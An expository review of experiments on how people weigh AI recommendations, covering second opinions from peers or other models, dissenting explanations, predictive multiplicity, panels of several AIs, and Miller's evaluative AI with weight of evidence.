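A student who first guesses 1905, sees an adviser's 1830 and settles on 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27, which was also the average in the experiment. Weighting both opinions equally would give 0.5, and the advisers were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the students. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Even this limited use of advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45. Giving the advice more weight would have added little, so most of the benefit came from using it at all.

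Two further experiments varied the distance between the advice and the student's first estimate. In the first, the more knowledgeable students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17, while the less knowledgeable students weighted their own estimate and the adviser's roughly equally at every distance. Experts are therefore likely to discount the advice that most contradicts their own view.

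In the last experiment, Yaniv made up the advice by shifting each student's own estimate up or down by a fixed number of years. The students still moved toward the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They did give more weight to advice that happened to point toward the truth, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The result matters for any system that produces disagreement on demand, because that disagreement may also contain no information.

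People's use of advice may not rise or fall steadily with its distance from their own estimate. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze and colleagues, 2015), people estimated how far apart European capitals are, and they discounted both advice very close to their own estimate and advice very far from it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed these data along with other studies and found that people tend to ignore advice, adopt it completely or settle somewhere between. A yes-or-no decision has no middle option, so advice either changes the answer or changes only the person's confidence in it.

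When advisers conflict, people tend to favour whoever agrees with them. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave students two, four or eight opinions on each date they estimated. The students mostly ignored the opinions farthest from their own, which the researchers call egocentric trimming. They would have been more accurate if they had instead ignored those farthest from the group's consensus.

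The same thing seems to happen when both advisers are machines. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AIs. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of the chances to correct themselves with the AIs' help, but they missed 64.5% when one of the AIs confirmed their wrong answer. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned more than 10% of their correct answers, compared with 1.7% overall. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found in *More Isn't Always Better* that, with larger panels of AIs, one dissenter eased the pressure to conform but wide disagreement confused people.

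### A second opinion on every case

In their first experiment, Lu, Wang and Yin recruited 428 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read the same 20 film reviews, 280 to 300 words long, and judged whether each was positive or negative. The correct answer was based on the reviewer's star rating. Everyone saw an AI recommendation for each review, and 15 of the 20 recommendations were right. The researchers deliberately kept the model weak so they could observe both overreliance and underreliance. Participants saw the recommendation before giving any answer of their own, which made this a concurrent protocol, unlike the judge-advisor experiments, where participants answered first.

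The second opinions came from 34 other workers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. The researchers picked three trios from these workers: the three who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. One group of participants saw no second opinion. The other participants each saw a second opinion beside every AI recommendation. It was the verdict of a randomly chosen member of one trio, given without reasons.

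The table compares each group with the participants who saw only the AI. The effect sizes are Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.

| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Fall in overreliance | Rise in underreliance | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (high agreement) | 0.26 | 0.14 | No significant change |
| 51% (medium agreement) | 0.31 | 0.17 | Longer (0.17) |
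| 30% (low agreement) | 0.44 | 0.22 | Longer (0.15) |

Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. In the high-agreement group, participants followed about 12 percentage points fewer of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 6 points more of the right ones. With 5 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, that is about 0.6 of a review gained and 0.9 lost. With a more accurate AI, the same shift would produce a larger net loss.

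The tests behind these figures treat the 8,560 decisions as if each came from a different person. One person's 20 decisions resemble each other, so the tests overstate how certain the results are. The pattern is still believable, because it appeared in all three groups and mostly appeared again in the second experiment.

Participants who saw the low-agreement peers were also more confident in their correct decisions than those who saw only the AI. This may be only a selection effect, because people who stick to a correct answer after a stranger contradicts it probably had better grounds for it.

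### What the disagreement was worth

Lu, Wang and Yin also report how often each trio agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Readers can use these rates to calculate how accurate the peers were and how useful their dissent was.

| Peers | Peers' own accuracy | Reviews on which they disagreed with the AI, out of 20 | Share of those on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
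| High agreement | 72% | 4.7 | 43% |
| Medium agreement | 52% | 10 | 27% |
| Low agreement | 42% | 14 | 26% |

The AI was wrong on 25% of all the reviews, so dissent from the medium- and low-agreement peers was almost useless as a warning. The low-agreement peers did worse than a coin toss, yet they influenced the participants most. When the high-agreement peers dissented, the chance of an AI error rose from 25% to 43%. The AI was still more likely to be right than wrong, so someone with no view of their own about a review would have done best to follow it every time.

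The researchers then asked how participants reacted on individual reviews. They fitted logistic regressions that predict whether a participant follows the AI, with one model for the reviews on which it was right and another for those on which it was wrong. Both allow for differences between participants and between reviews, so they avoid the problem of treating every decision as independent. Converted from log-odds into percentages, the coefficients give these chances that a typical participant follows the AI on a typical review:

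| What the participant saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation only | 87% | 79% |
| High-agreement peer agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Medium-agreement peer agreed | 84% | 64% |
| Low-agreement peer agreed | 83% | 66% |
| High-agreement peer disagreed | 67% | 55% |
| Medium-agreement peer disagreed | 72% | 59% |
| Low-agreement peer disagreed | 73% | 49% |

Every kind of disagreement significantly reduced reliance on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. For the high- and medium-agreement peers, reliance fell by almost the same amount in log-odds when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Participants seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to trust the AI less on that review, without working out whether the AI or the peer was correct.

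Surprisingly, no kind of peer agreement made people trust the AI more. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it significantly less than the control group did, even if the peer had endorsed the same wrong answer. Lu, Wang and Yin suggest that people use the overall rate of agreement as a rough gauge of the AI's accuracy. Someone who has seen the peer and the AI disagree several times may trust the AI less on every review, including those where the two agree.

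Participants in the high-agreement group got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap between how often they followed right recommendations and how often they followed wrong ones was about six points wider. This improvement probably came partly from the information in the peers' dissent and partly from participants relying on their own reading when they trusted the AI less. The improvement was not enough to raise accuracy when three in four recommendations were right.

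### The same opinions under an AI's name

The researchers ran a second experiment with 516 new participants to test whether the source of the second opinion matters. They reused the high- and low-agreement peers' verdicts, telling some participants that the verdicts came from another worker and others that they came from a second AI model trained with a different algorithm.

Labeling the second opinion as a human's or an AI's made little difference. In all four conditions with a second opinion, participants relied on the AI less and rejected more of its correct recommendations. Overreliance fell in three of the four, but not when high-agreement opinions were labeled as an AI's. No condition significantly improved accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group when high-agreement opinions were labeled as an AI's, and it was also lower when low-agreement opinions were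 labeled as a human's. These two conditions have no obvious connection, and the label had no significant effect on accuracy overall, so it may be chance that accuracy fell in these two in particular.

The regression results for this experiment are less clear. Low-agreement dissent again reduced reliance on both right and wrong recommendations. High-agreement dissent significantly reduced reliance when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong, which is when less reliance would have helped. Each participant saw only about two such cases, so the model had little data on them. Participants who believed that the second opinion came from an AI were also much less likely to follow a right recommendation when the low-agreement source agreed with it. They may have decided that this source was usually wrong and treated its agreement as evidence against the first AI.

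Lu, Wang and Yin conclude that another model could give the second opinion when no colleague is available. Their experiment supports only part of that, because every opinion labelled as AI was a human judgement. It shows that people react similarly to the same opinion whether it is attributed to a person or an AI. A real second model would disagree with the first on different cases than people would. If it had been trained on similar data, it might repeat the first model's mistakes, and its agreement would then be poor evidence that the recommendation was right.

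### Second opinions on request

In both experiments, much of the harm came from second opinions that disagreed with the AI on reviews it had got right. A system can't avoid these cases directly because it can't identify them. But people followed right recommendations somewhat more often than wrong ones, so they may have some sense of when a recommendation might be wrong. The third experiment, with 336 participants, therefore replaced the automatic second opinion with a "Request" button.

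Among everyone who had the button, underreliance rose significantly with both high-agreement peers (d = 0.12) and low-agreement peers (d = 0.16), while overreliance and accuracy did not change significantly. The one clear gain was that second opinions no longer slowed decisions.

The more favourable result comes from an exploratory analysis of the people who pressed the button at least once. In the high-agreement condition, 31 people did so, about a third of the group. They followed 47% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 61% for comparable people in the control group (p = 0.009). Underreliance did not rise significantly, and the reported averages imply that both groups rejected about a fifth of the right recommendations. Accuracy was 73% for those who pressed the button, not significantly different from 69% for the comparable control participants. In the low-agreement condition,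 the 44 people who pressed the button also followed fewer wrong recommendations, but they rejected more right ones.

To find comparable people, the researchers used propensity score matching. They fitted a model that predicts whether someone was in the control group or the high-agreement condition from information participants provided, including age, gender, education, programming experience and their score on a short test of reflective thinking. They then matched each of the 31 with the control participant whose predicted value was closest. The same control participant could be matched with several people.

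The matched pairs are alike on those details but may still differ in whatever led someone to press the button. People who asked for a second opinion may have been reading more carefully, or may have trusted the AI less from the start. Either would have led them to catch more AI errors even without a second opinion. Some of their partners in the control group would also have asked if they'd had the button, but nobody can tell which ones. Comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't avoids this problem, because the button was assigned at random. In that comparison, the benefit disappears.

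Lu, Wang and Yin suggest that letting people request a second opinion might help because people ask more often when the AI is wrong, and because high-agreement peers seldom mislead them when the AI is right. The evidence for the first reason is weak. In the high-agreement condition, people who used the button asked on 51% of the wrong recommendations and 47% of the right ones, and the difference across both conditions was only marginal (p = 0.086). About 27% of their requests therefore concerned a wrong recommendation, compared with 25% if they had asked at random. The second reason was equally true in the first experiment, yet the same peers increased underreliance there.

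In the high-agreement condition, two-thirds of participants never asked for a second opinion and the rest asked on about half the reviews, so only about one decision in six came with one. Yet underreliance rose almost as much as when everyone saw an opinion every time (0.12 against 0.14). The people who asked were no worse than their partners on this measure, so much of the rise probably came from people who never saw a second opinion. Seeing the button may have made people think the AI was unreliable, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the experiment can't show that letting people choose solved the problem.

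A better test would randomly encourage some participants to ask for a second opinion, then compare everyone who was encouraged with everyone who wasn't. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) at least separates seeking advice from using it. In its forecasting game, participants see advice automatically in one block and must enter a code within a time limit to get it in another.

*Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) proposes that people look for more opinions when the first advice is far from their own estimate. If reviewers of AI do the same, they will ask for a second opinion when the AI contradicts them and not when they share its mistake. Some of the melanoma clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025) said they turned to an AI for a second opinion when they were still unsure after using their own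 judgement, much as they would turn to a colleague. A request button relies on this habit, which could make professionals' requests better targeted than the crowdworkers' were. It would still miss the cases in which a clinician is confident and wrong.

### From film reviews to professional work

Participants took a median of 176 seconds to complete the whole first experiment, which included 20 reviews totalling almost 6,000 words. Most of them can't have read the reviews in full. They may have relied mainly on the AI recommendation and the peer's verdict, which would explain why they reacted to dissent without judging whether it was right. Lu, Wang and Yin argue that such haste is realistic for data labelling, where workers are also in a hurry, and warn against applying the results to high-stakes decisions.

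Several other features make the results hard to transfer. In the pilot, workers judging alone were right on 64% of the reviews and the AI on 75%, so many participants had good reason to rely on it. A specialist may be more accurate than the AI, and has an independent view to compare with both opinions. The second opinion came from an unknown worker and included no reasons, whereas a doctor usually knows which colleagues to trust and can ask them why they disagree. Reasons might help reviewers judge the dissent on its merits, which is the aim of dissenting explanations.

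No replication with professionals seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest study is *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), one of whose authors works for the company that makes the AI. Four radiologists gave a second reading of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. On each case they saw the marks of a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, and could keep, delete or add marks. The kind of first reader and whether the radiologists knew which it was were assigned at random. They saw only one earlier opinion on each case, not two conflicting ones.

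Here the label did affect the radiologists' decisions. They corrected a first reader's error in 19% of readings when they knew the source and in 14% when they did not. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. The radiologists also seem to have judged the marks by what the image showed. They rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses, which are presumably harder to dismiss by eye. This is closer to discriminating between correct and incorrect advice than anything in the film-review experiments. But final accuracy was still lower after an AI reading (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms than the second readers removed.

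In other studies of professionals, clinicians see the AI's advice only after giving their own answer, so the AI is the second opinion. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) tested this way more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnostic task. Average accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and ignoring the AI was a more common problem than trusting it too much.

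Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found the same reluctance among dermatologists. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. They kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. They kept right answers more often, and accepted the AI's corrections less often, than an earlier sample of laypeople who had classified paintings by period. In a group like this, a routine second opinion against the AI could prevent few cases of overreliance and could easily make underreliance worse.

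Some clinicians are easier to sway than the dermatologists. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the AI's incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. That left far more overreliance for a second opinion to correct than there was among the dermatologists. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, though its experiments gave them much less patient information than they would have in practice. A hospital considering second opinions would therefore need to measure how often its own staff follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones, because job titles and medical degrees don't reliably predict either.

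## Explanations from models that disagree

The peers in the film-review experiments gave verdicts without reasons, so participants could not check whether a peer's disagreement had any basis. If the second opinion comes from another model, software can show that model's reasons too. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested whether this helps people notice an AI's mistakes. The method works because two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree on the same case.

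### Why equally accurate models give different answers

A model is trained to make few errors overall, and different models can often make the same number of errors in many different ways. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) show this in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* with an example of 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. A case is positive if it has exactly one of the features.

| Features present | Cases | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
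|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| Second only | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| First only | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| Both | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

All four models are linear, meaning they add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. No linear model can fit this pattern completely, and the best get 75 cases right. Each of the four gets a different group wrong, so any two disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same answer from all four. A developer can't choose between them on accuracy.

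The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where different models predict about equally well, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error rate is within a chosen margin of the best model's. On COMPAS, a much-studied dataset about criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model 1% less accurate than the best one whose predictions differed from the best model's for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model in the set the developer picked.

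*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found that models disagree most on cases near the decision boundary, where the evidence is almost balanced, and that these disagreements disproportionately affect people from minority groups. A second model could therefore direct a reviewer's attention to cases near the first model's decision boundary.

### Dissenting explanations and the disagreement rate

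Reingold and colleagues start with two classifiers, f and g, trained on the same data. For a case x, f(x) is the first model's prediction and e(f, x) is the explanation for it, such as a list of the words that counted most. Then:

e(g, x) is a dissenting explanation for e(f, x) if f(x) ≠ g(x)

The definition doesn't restrict how the explanation is made, so any method that can explain one model's prediction can produce a dissenting explanation, as long as a second model makes a different prediction.

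How often that happens is the disagreement rate, δ(f, g), the share of cases on which the two predictions differ. For yes-or-no questions it can't exceed the sum of the two error rates:

δ(f, g) ≤ Err(f) + Err(g)

When two models give opposite answers, one of them is wrong. Suppose model f is wrong on 12 of 100 cases and model g on 20. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 32 cases. Each shared mistake reduces that number by two. With 8 shared mistakes, they disagree on 16 cases, of which f gets 4 wrong and g gets 12 wrong. If g also makes all 12 of f's mistakes, they disagree on only 8 cases, and g is wrong on all of them.

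When two models are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. If both are wrong on 12 cases in 100, the chance that f is wrong rises from 12% to 50% when g disagrees. That is a far more useful warning than the one from the film-review peers. But reviewers can't use disagreement to find mistakes that the models share.

### How many mistakes models share

Similarly accurate models sometimes share most of their errors. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 such models on records from prisons in Catalonia. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a released prisoner 91% of the time, and for nearly 70% of people all 78 agreed. They also derived a formula for the lowest average agreement that a set of models can have. For a large set in which each model is wrong on 35% of cases,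 roughly the error rate of their basic models on the test data, the formula gives about 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models' errors largely overlapped, even though the models weighted the features very differently.

They suggest that this may be partly because they imposed extra requirements, such as that a worse record could never lower the risk score. They would also settle the remaining conflicts by giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, instead of asking anyone to weigh them. On the test data, this rule wrongly flagged 28% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for a basic model, but it missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17%.

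Language models share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

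Even when most models give the same wrong answer, another may give the right one, but it can be hard to identify. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A designer who adds one more language model as a second opinion can therefore expect it to miss many of the first one's mistakes.

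### Training a model to disagree

Designers can also train a second model to disagree with the first. Reingold and colleagues tried two global methods, which aim to maximize disagreement across all cases while keeping the second model accurate.

The first adds a penalty. The new model g minimises its usual loss on the correct labels y, plus λ times its loss on the opposite of f's predictions:

average of [ loss(g(x), y) + λ · loss(g(x), opposite of f(x)) ]

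The second keeps the same loss but gives a weight of 1 + λ to every training case that f got wrong and a weight of 1 to the rest.

If the loss counts mistakes, the two methods do the same thing in different proportions. The penalty gives f's mistakes a weight of 1 + λ and the cases f got right a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the mistakes count three times as much as the cases f got right. At λ = 1, the cases f got right stop counting. Above that, g does better by getting them wrong, which may be why Reingold and colleagues found training unstable at large values of λ.

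Both methods were tested on the task of telling real hotel reviews from fake ones. The main model was wrong on 38 of 320 test reviews. The last column below is calculated from that number and the published rates.

| Method | λ | Second model's accuracy | Reviews on which the models disagreed | Share of those on which the second model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 89% | 8.7% | 55% |
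| Penalty | 0.25 | 86% | 10.9% | 37% |
| Penalty | 0.5 | 81% | 16.6% | 26% |
| Weights | 0 | 86% | 8.7% | 39% |
| Weights | 10 | 85% | 10.8% | 39% |
| Weights | 50 | 83% | 14.9% | 32% |

The rows with λ = 0 show ordinary second models, which were not trained to disagree. The strongest penalty nearly doubled the number of disagreements, from about 28 to 53, but the number in which the second model was right fell slightly, from 15 to 14. The weights did better, adding about 20 disagreements, and the second model was right in 4 or 5 of them. On a second dataset, about people's incomes, a weight of only λ = 5 cut the second model's accuracy from 77% to 56%. Designers who want useful disagreement would probably do best to train an ordinary second model and accept that it will seldom disagree.

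Even the most accurate second model caught only 15 of the 38 mistakes, and the global methods never produced disagreement on more than about a sixth of the hotel reviews. So Reingold and colleagues also proposed local methods, which produce a dissenting model for one chosen case. One of these methods adds the case to the training data with the opposite label and trains a new model. With 1,280 training reviews, this changed the answer 54% of the time. The added case has more influence when there is less training data. With 320 reviews, the answer changed 91% of the time and the model was still 84% accurate, but with 80 reviews accuracy fell to 68%.

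The other local method trains an already trained neural network further on the single case until its answer changes. This took 20 steps or fewer for nearly 80% of reviews, and the network was about 88% accurate afterward. But when fewer than five steps were enough, the new explanation added little, because the two models' lists of the most important words overlapped by 95%.

If a system can produce dissent on any case, the existence of dissent doesn't signal that the main model is wrong. If the system showed dissent on all 320 hotel reviews, the dissent would be right 12% of the time, which is how often the main model is wrong. Such dissent resembles the advice that Yaniv made up by shifting students' own estimates. The students changed their estimates in response but did not become more accurate. The number of steps needed to change an answer might be informative, since an answer that changes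 easily was presumably close to the decision boundary, but Reingold and colleagues did not test whether those answers were more often wrong.

### The hotel-review experiment

Their experiment with people used ordinary models instead. The main model was a linear classifier with 87% accuracy, and the second was a small neural network with 79%. The reviews came from a set of 1,600 about hotels in Chicago. Half were real. Crowdworkers who had seen only a hotel's name and website wrote the other half. LIME, a program that approximates a model near one case with a simpler model, picked out the 15 words that mattered most to each prediction.

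Each of the 178 participants judged the same 20 reviews with the same 20 AI recommendations, 8 of them wrong. Chance decided which of four displays they saw:

- the prediction alone
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted
- the same display, followed by the second model's opposite prediction with its own supporting words
- the prediction, with the main model's evidence for both answers highlighted

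People who saw the dissenting explanation followed fewer of the 8 wrong recommendations than people who saw a single explanation (p < 0.001), and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. People who saw the dissenting explanation also followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw one model's evidence for both answers (p = 0.009), so more text or a more balanced display can't fully explain the effect.

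Dissent could have made people reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones without lowering accuracy. Reingold and colleagues correctly argue that accuracy would have dropped if dissent had only made people reject right recommendations. But with 12 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, accuracy stays the same if people follow the right ones two percentage points less often for every three-point drop on the wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right on 80 of 100 cases, a 15-point fall in overreliance would correct 3 decisions, but the matching 10-point fall in following right recommendations would make 8 right decisions wrong.

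Later, 45 more people judged the reviews without any AI and were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the unseen AI, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.12. It was 0.34 among participants given a single explanation, but close to the unaided level among those given a dissenting explanation. The dissent seems to have cancelled the AI's influence and returned people to their own judgement. One participant described consulting the AI briefly and then deciding from the details of the review.

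These participants could ignore the AI without losing accuracy, because it was right on only 60% of the reviews they saw, about the same as an unaided person. Its accuracy was normally 87%, but it was lower here because of how the reviews were selected. Dissenting explanations exist only where the models disagree, which happened on 32 of the 320 test reviews. The researchers chose 20 of those and balanced right and wrong predictions.

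This selection is realistic in one respect, because a working system would also show dissent only on disputed cases, where the main model is weaker. But users of such a system would see the models agree nine times in ten, whereas these participants saw every recommendation contradicted. They may have concluded that the AI was poor, as they reported trusting it less than the other groups did.

It is also unclear how often this second model would be right in practice when it disagrees with the first. If both published accuracy figures described the same 320 reviews, the second model could have been right in only three or four of the 32 disagreements, yet the experiment used eight reviews where it was right. The accuracy figures probably come from different data or training runs.

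### Agreement between photos and specifications

A newer experiment separated the effect of disagreement from that of a weaker AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All the participants had experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each listing once from the photos, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the assessment based on both as the AI recommendation. Half the participants also saw the other two assessments, and half of each group got written explanations.

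Each person judged 16 cars. The photo and specification assessments agreed on eight and conflicted on the other eight. The researchers picked listings so that the AI recommendation was right 75% of the time in both groups, which meant agreement gave no information about whether the recommendation was correct.

| Photo and specification assessments | Visible to the participant? | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
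|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Conflicted | No | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Conflicted | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% |

When people saw that the two assessments agreed, they followed the recommendation more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the assessments conflict had almost no effect, even though one of them always contradicted the recommendation. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that showing both assessments would help most when they conflicted.

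Participants who saw both assessments with explanations decided 66.9% of cases correctly, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the recommendation. Following every recommendation would have given 75%. Across the four groups, accuracy improved because people followed the AI more often, and they caught no more of its mistakes.

People overrode more wrong recommendations on conflicted listings even when they couldn't see the conflict, so those listings may have contained other clues that the recommendations were wrong. But only eight listings of each kind had wrong recommendations, so the difference could be chance.

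### Advice from three or five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba built a Rashomon set by training many decision trees and keeping the 30 to 36 that were right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases. In the main study, 260 people in Japan predicted somebody's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five of the trees with short written explanations, and answered again. Another 88 people saw advice from three trees presented with human names, faces and a chatty tone, but this made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

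Three advisers gave better results than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers were no better than three. When the five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the AI's, or from the majority of three AIs.

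| Task | Switched: one AI | Switched: three AIs agreed | Switched: two against one | Kept a right answer when three AIs agreed on the wrong one | Kept a right answer when two of three AIs were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People overrelied far less on the AIs when one of the three dissented, but they were also less willing to accept a correct majority. On the income task, they switched to the majority's correct answer 90% of the time when all three AIs agreed and 46% of the time when one dissented. People relied less on both right and wrong answers, as they did when peers dissented in the film-review experiments.

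Unanimous panels of these trees were right more often, so their agreement was informative, unlike agreement among the car assessments. Some of the extra switching was therefore sensible, as was some of the caution about divided panels.

### Why the results differ

The car experiment and the panels conflict less than they seem to. In both, people relied on the AI more when the opinions they saw agreed than when they were split. The car experiment also had a group that couldn't see the separate assessments, and comparing the two groups shows that agreement raised reliance but conflict did not lower it. The panel results may fit the same pattern. On all three tasks, people with one AI switched at a rate much closer to that of people with a divided panel than to that of people with a unanimous one. These rates come from different people and different mixes of cases, so the comparison is only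 suggestive.

The hotel experiment had no display in which two models agreed, so its result can't be explained that way. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have known what a conflict meant. The display did not indicate that a conflict might signal a mistake, and each explanation covered only its own kind of evidence, so nothing explained why the photos and the specifications supported different predictions. That may have mattered, but the hotel display didn't explain what disagreement meant either. It showed only that another model predicted the opposite, and people reacted strongly.

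The tasks also gave people different reasons to doubt the AI. Hotel participants saw disagreement with the AI on all 20 reviews, and car participants saw it on half of their listings. The photo assessments tended to rate prices as reasonable, so a buyer who noticed this might have ignored the unfavorable ones.

The source of the dissent is probably the most important difference. The hotel dissent came from a separate model. The photo and specification assessments were parts of one system whose recommendation already combined both kinds of evidence, so a buyer could reasonably assume that the recommendation already accounted for the objection. The hotel experiment gives this explanation some support, because evidence for both answers from one model reduced overreliance less than dissent from a second model did. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also supports it.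 Researchers showed people a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This helped people when the model's first answer was right, but did not help them meaningfully when it was wrong.

However, the hotel experiment didn't isolate the effect of opposing reasons, because the second model also gave an opposing verdict, while the display of one model's mixed evidence ended in a single verdict. Nobody saw the second model's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show that adding reasons to a simple signal of disagreement can increase overreliance, although Mishra and colleagues cite it for that claim. In the film-review experiments, verdicts shown without highlighted words also reduced reliance, so the highlighting may have contributed little.

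To find out whether a second model's reasons help, researchers would have to show some people only its verdict and others the verdict with its reasons. Both groups would have to see an ordinary mix of cases, in which the models mostly agree. If the reasons help, people who see them should reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones.

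## Evidence for and against each possible answer

Reviewers read a dissenting explanation after the AI recommendation, so the recommended answer already has an advantage. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed leaving the recommendation out. In his scheme, evaluative AI, the reviewer picks a possible answer, or hypothesis, and the system lists the findings for and against it. The reviewer can examine other hypotheses the same way before deciding.

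Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system highlights the three most likely without recommending one. A clinician who suspects basal cell carcinoma opens that diagnosis to see the evidence for and against it. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The clinician might then open melanoma to see how the same findings affect that diagnosis.

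### Reasons for withholding the recommendation

Miller worries mainly that a recommendation and its explanation make reviewers fixate on one answer. He also wants reviewers to control which possibilities they examine, partly because experts already seem to work that way. In studies by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, experts used intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then checked them one by one.

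Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, which Miller cites, suggests that it helps to reach a conclusion quickly and then look for evidence against it. Trainees who did this made the best decisions. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

The hotel-review participants saw objections to the AI's answer, whereas a reviewer using evaluative AI sees objections to their own. The system also lists evidence against every hypothesis, including the most likely one, so objections don't in themselves suggest that the AI is unreliable. Reviewers may therefore be less likely to lose trust in all its predictions alike, as can happen with other designs. However, they don't get the model's overall judgement, which is a disadvantage if the model is usually right. That judgement isn't fully hidden either, since a reviewer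 who opens every hypothesis can often see which one has the most support.

Miller thinks that making people answer before they see the recommendation doesn't go far enough, because the system still provides support for just one answer. He recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and with time to think, not for all decisions.

Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the scheme probably demands more effort. In a survey at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who comments on your ideas to one who announces and defends an answer. But they were only choosing between descriptions, and Miller expects that people who have to do the extra work will often avoid it.

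### Weight of evidence

A system needs some way to decide which findings support a hypothesis and how strongly. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence, a measure that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of how much likelier a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

weight of evidence = log₂ [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false) ]

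The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the logarithm is base 2, the weight is in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight opposes it, and zero means the finding makes no difference.

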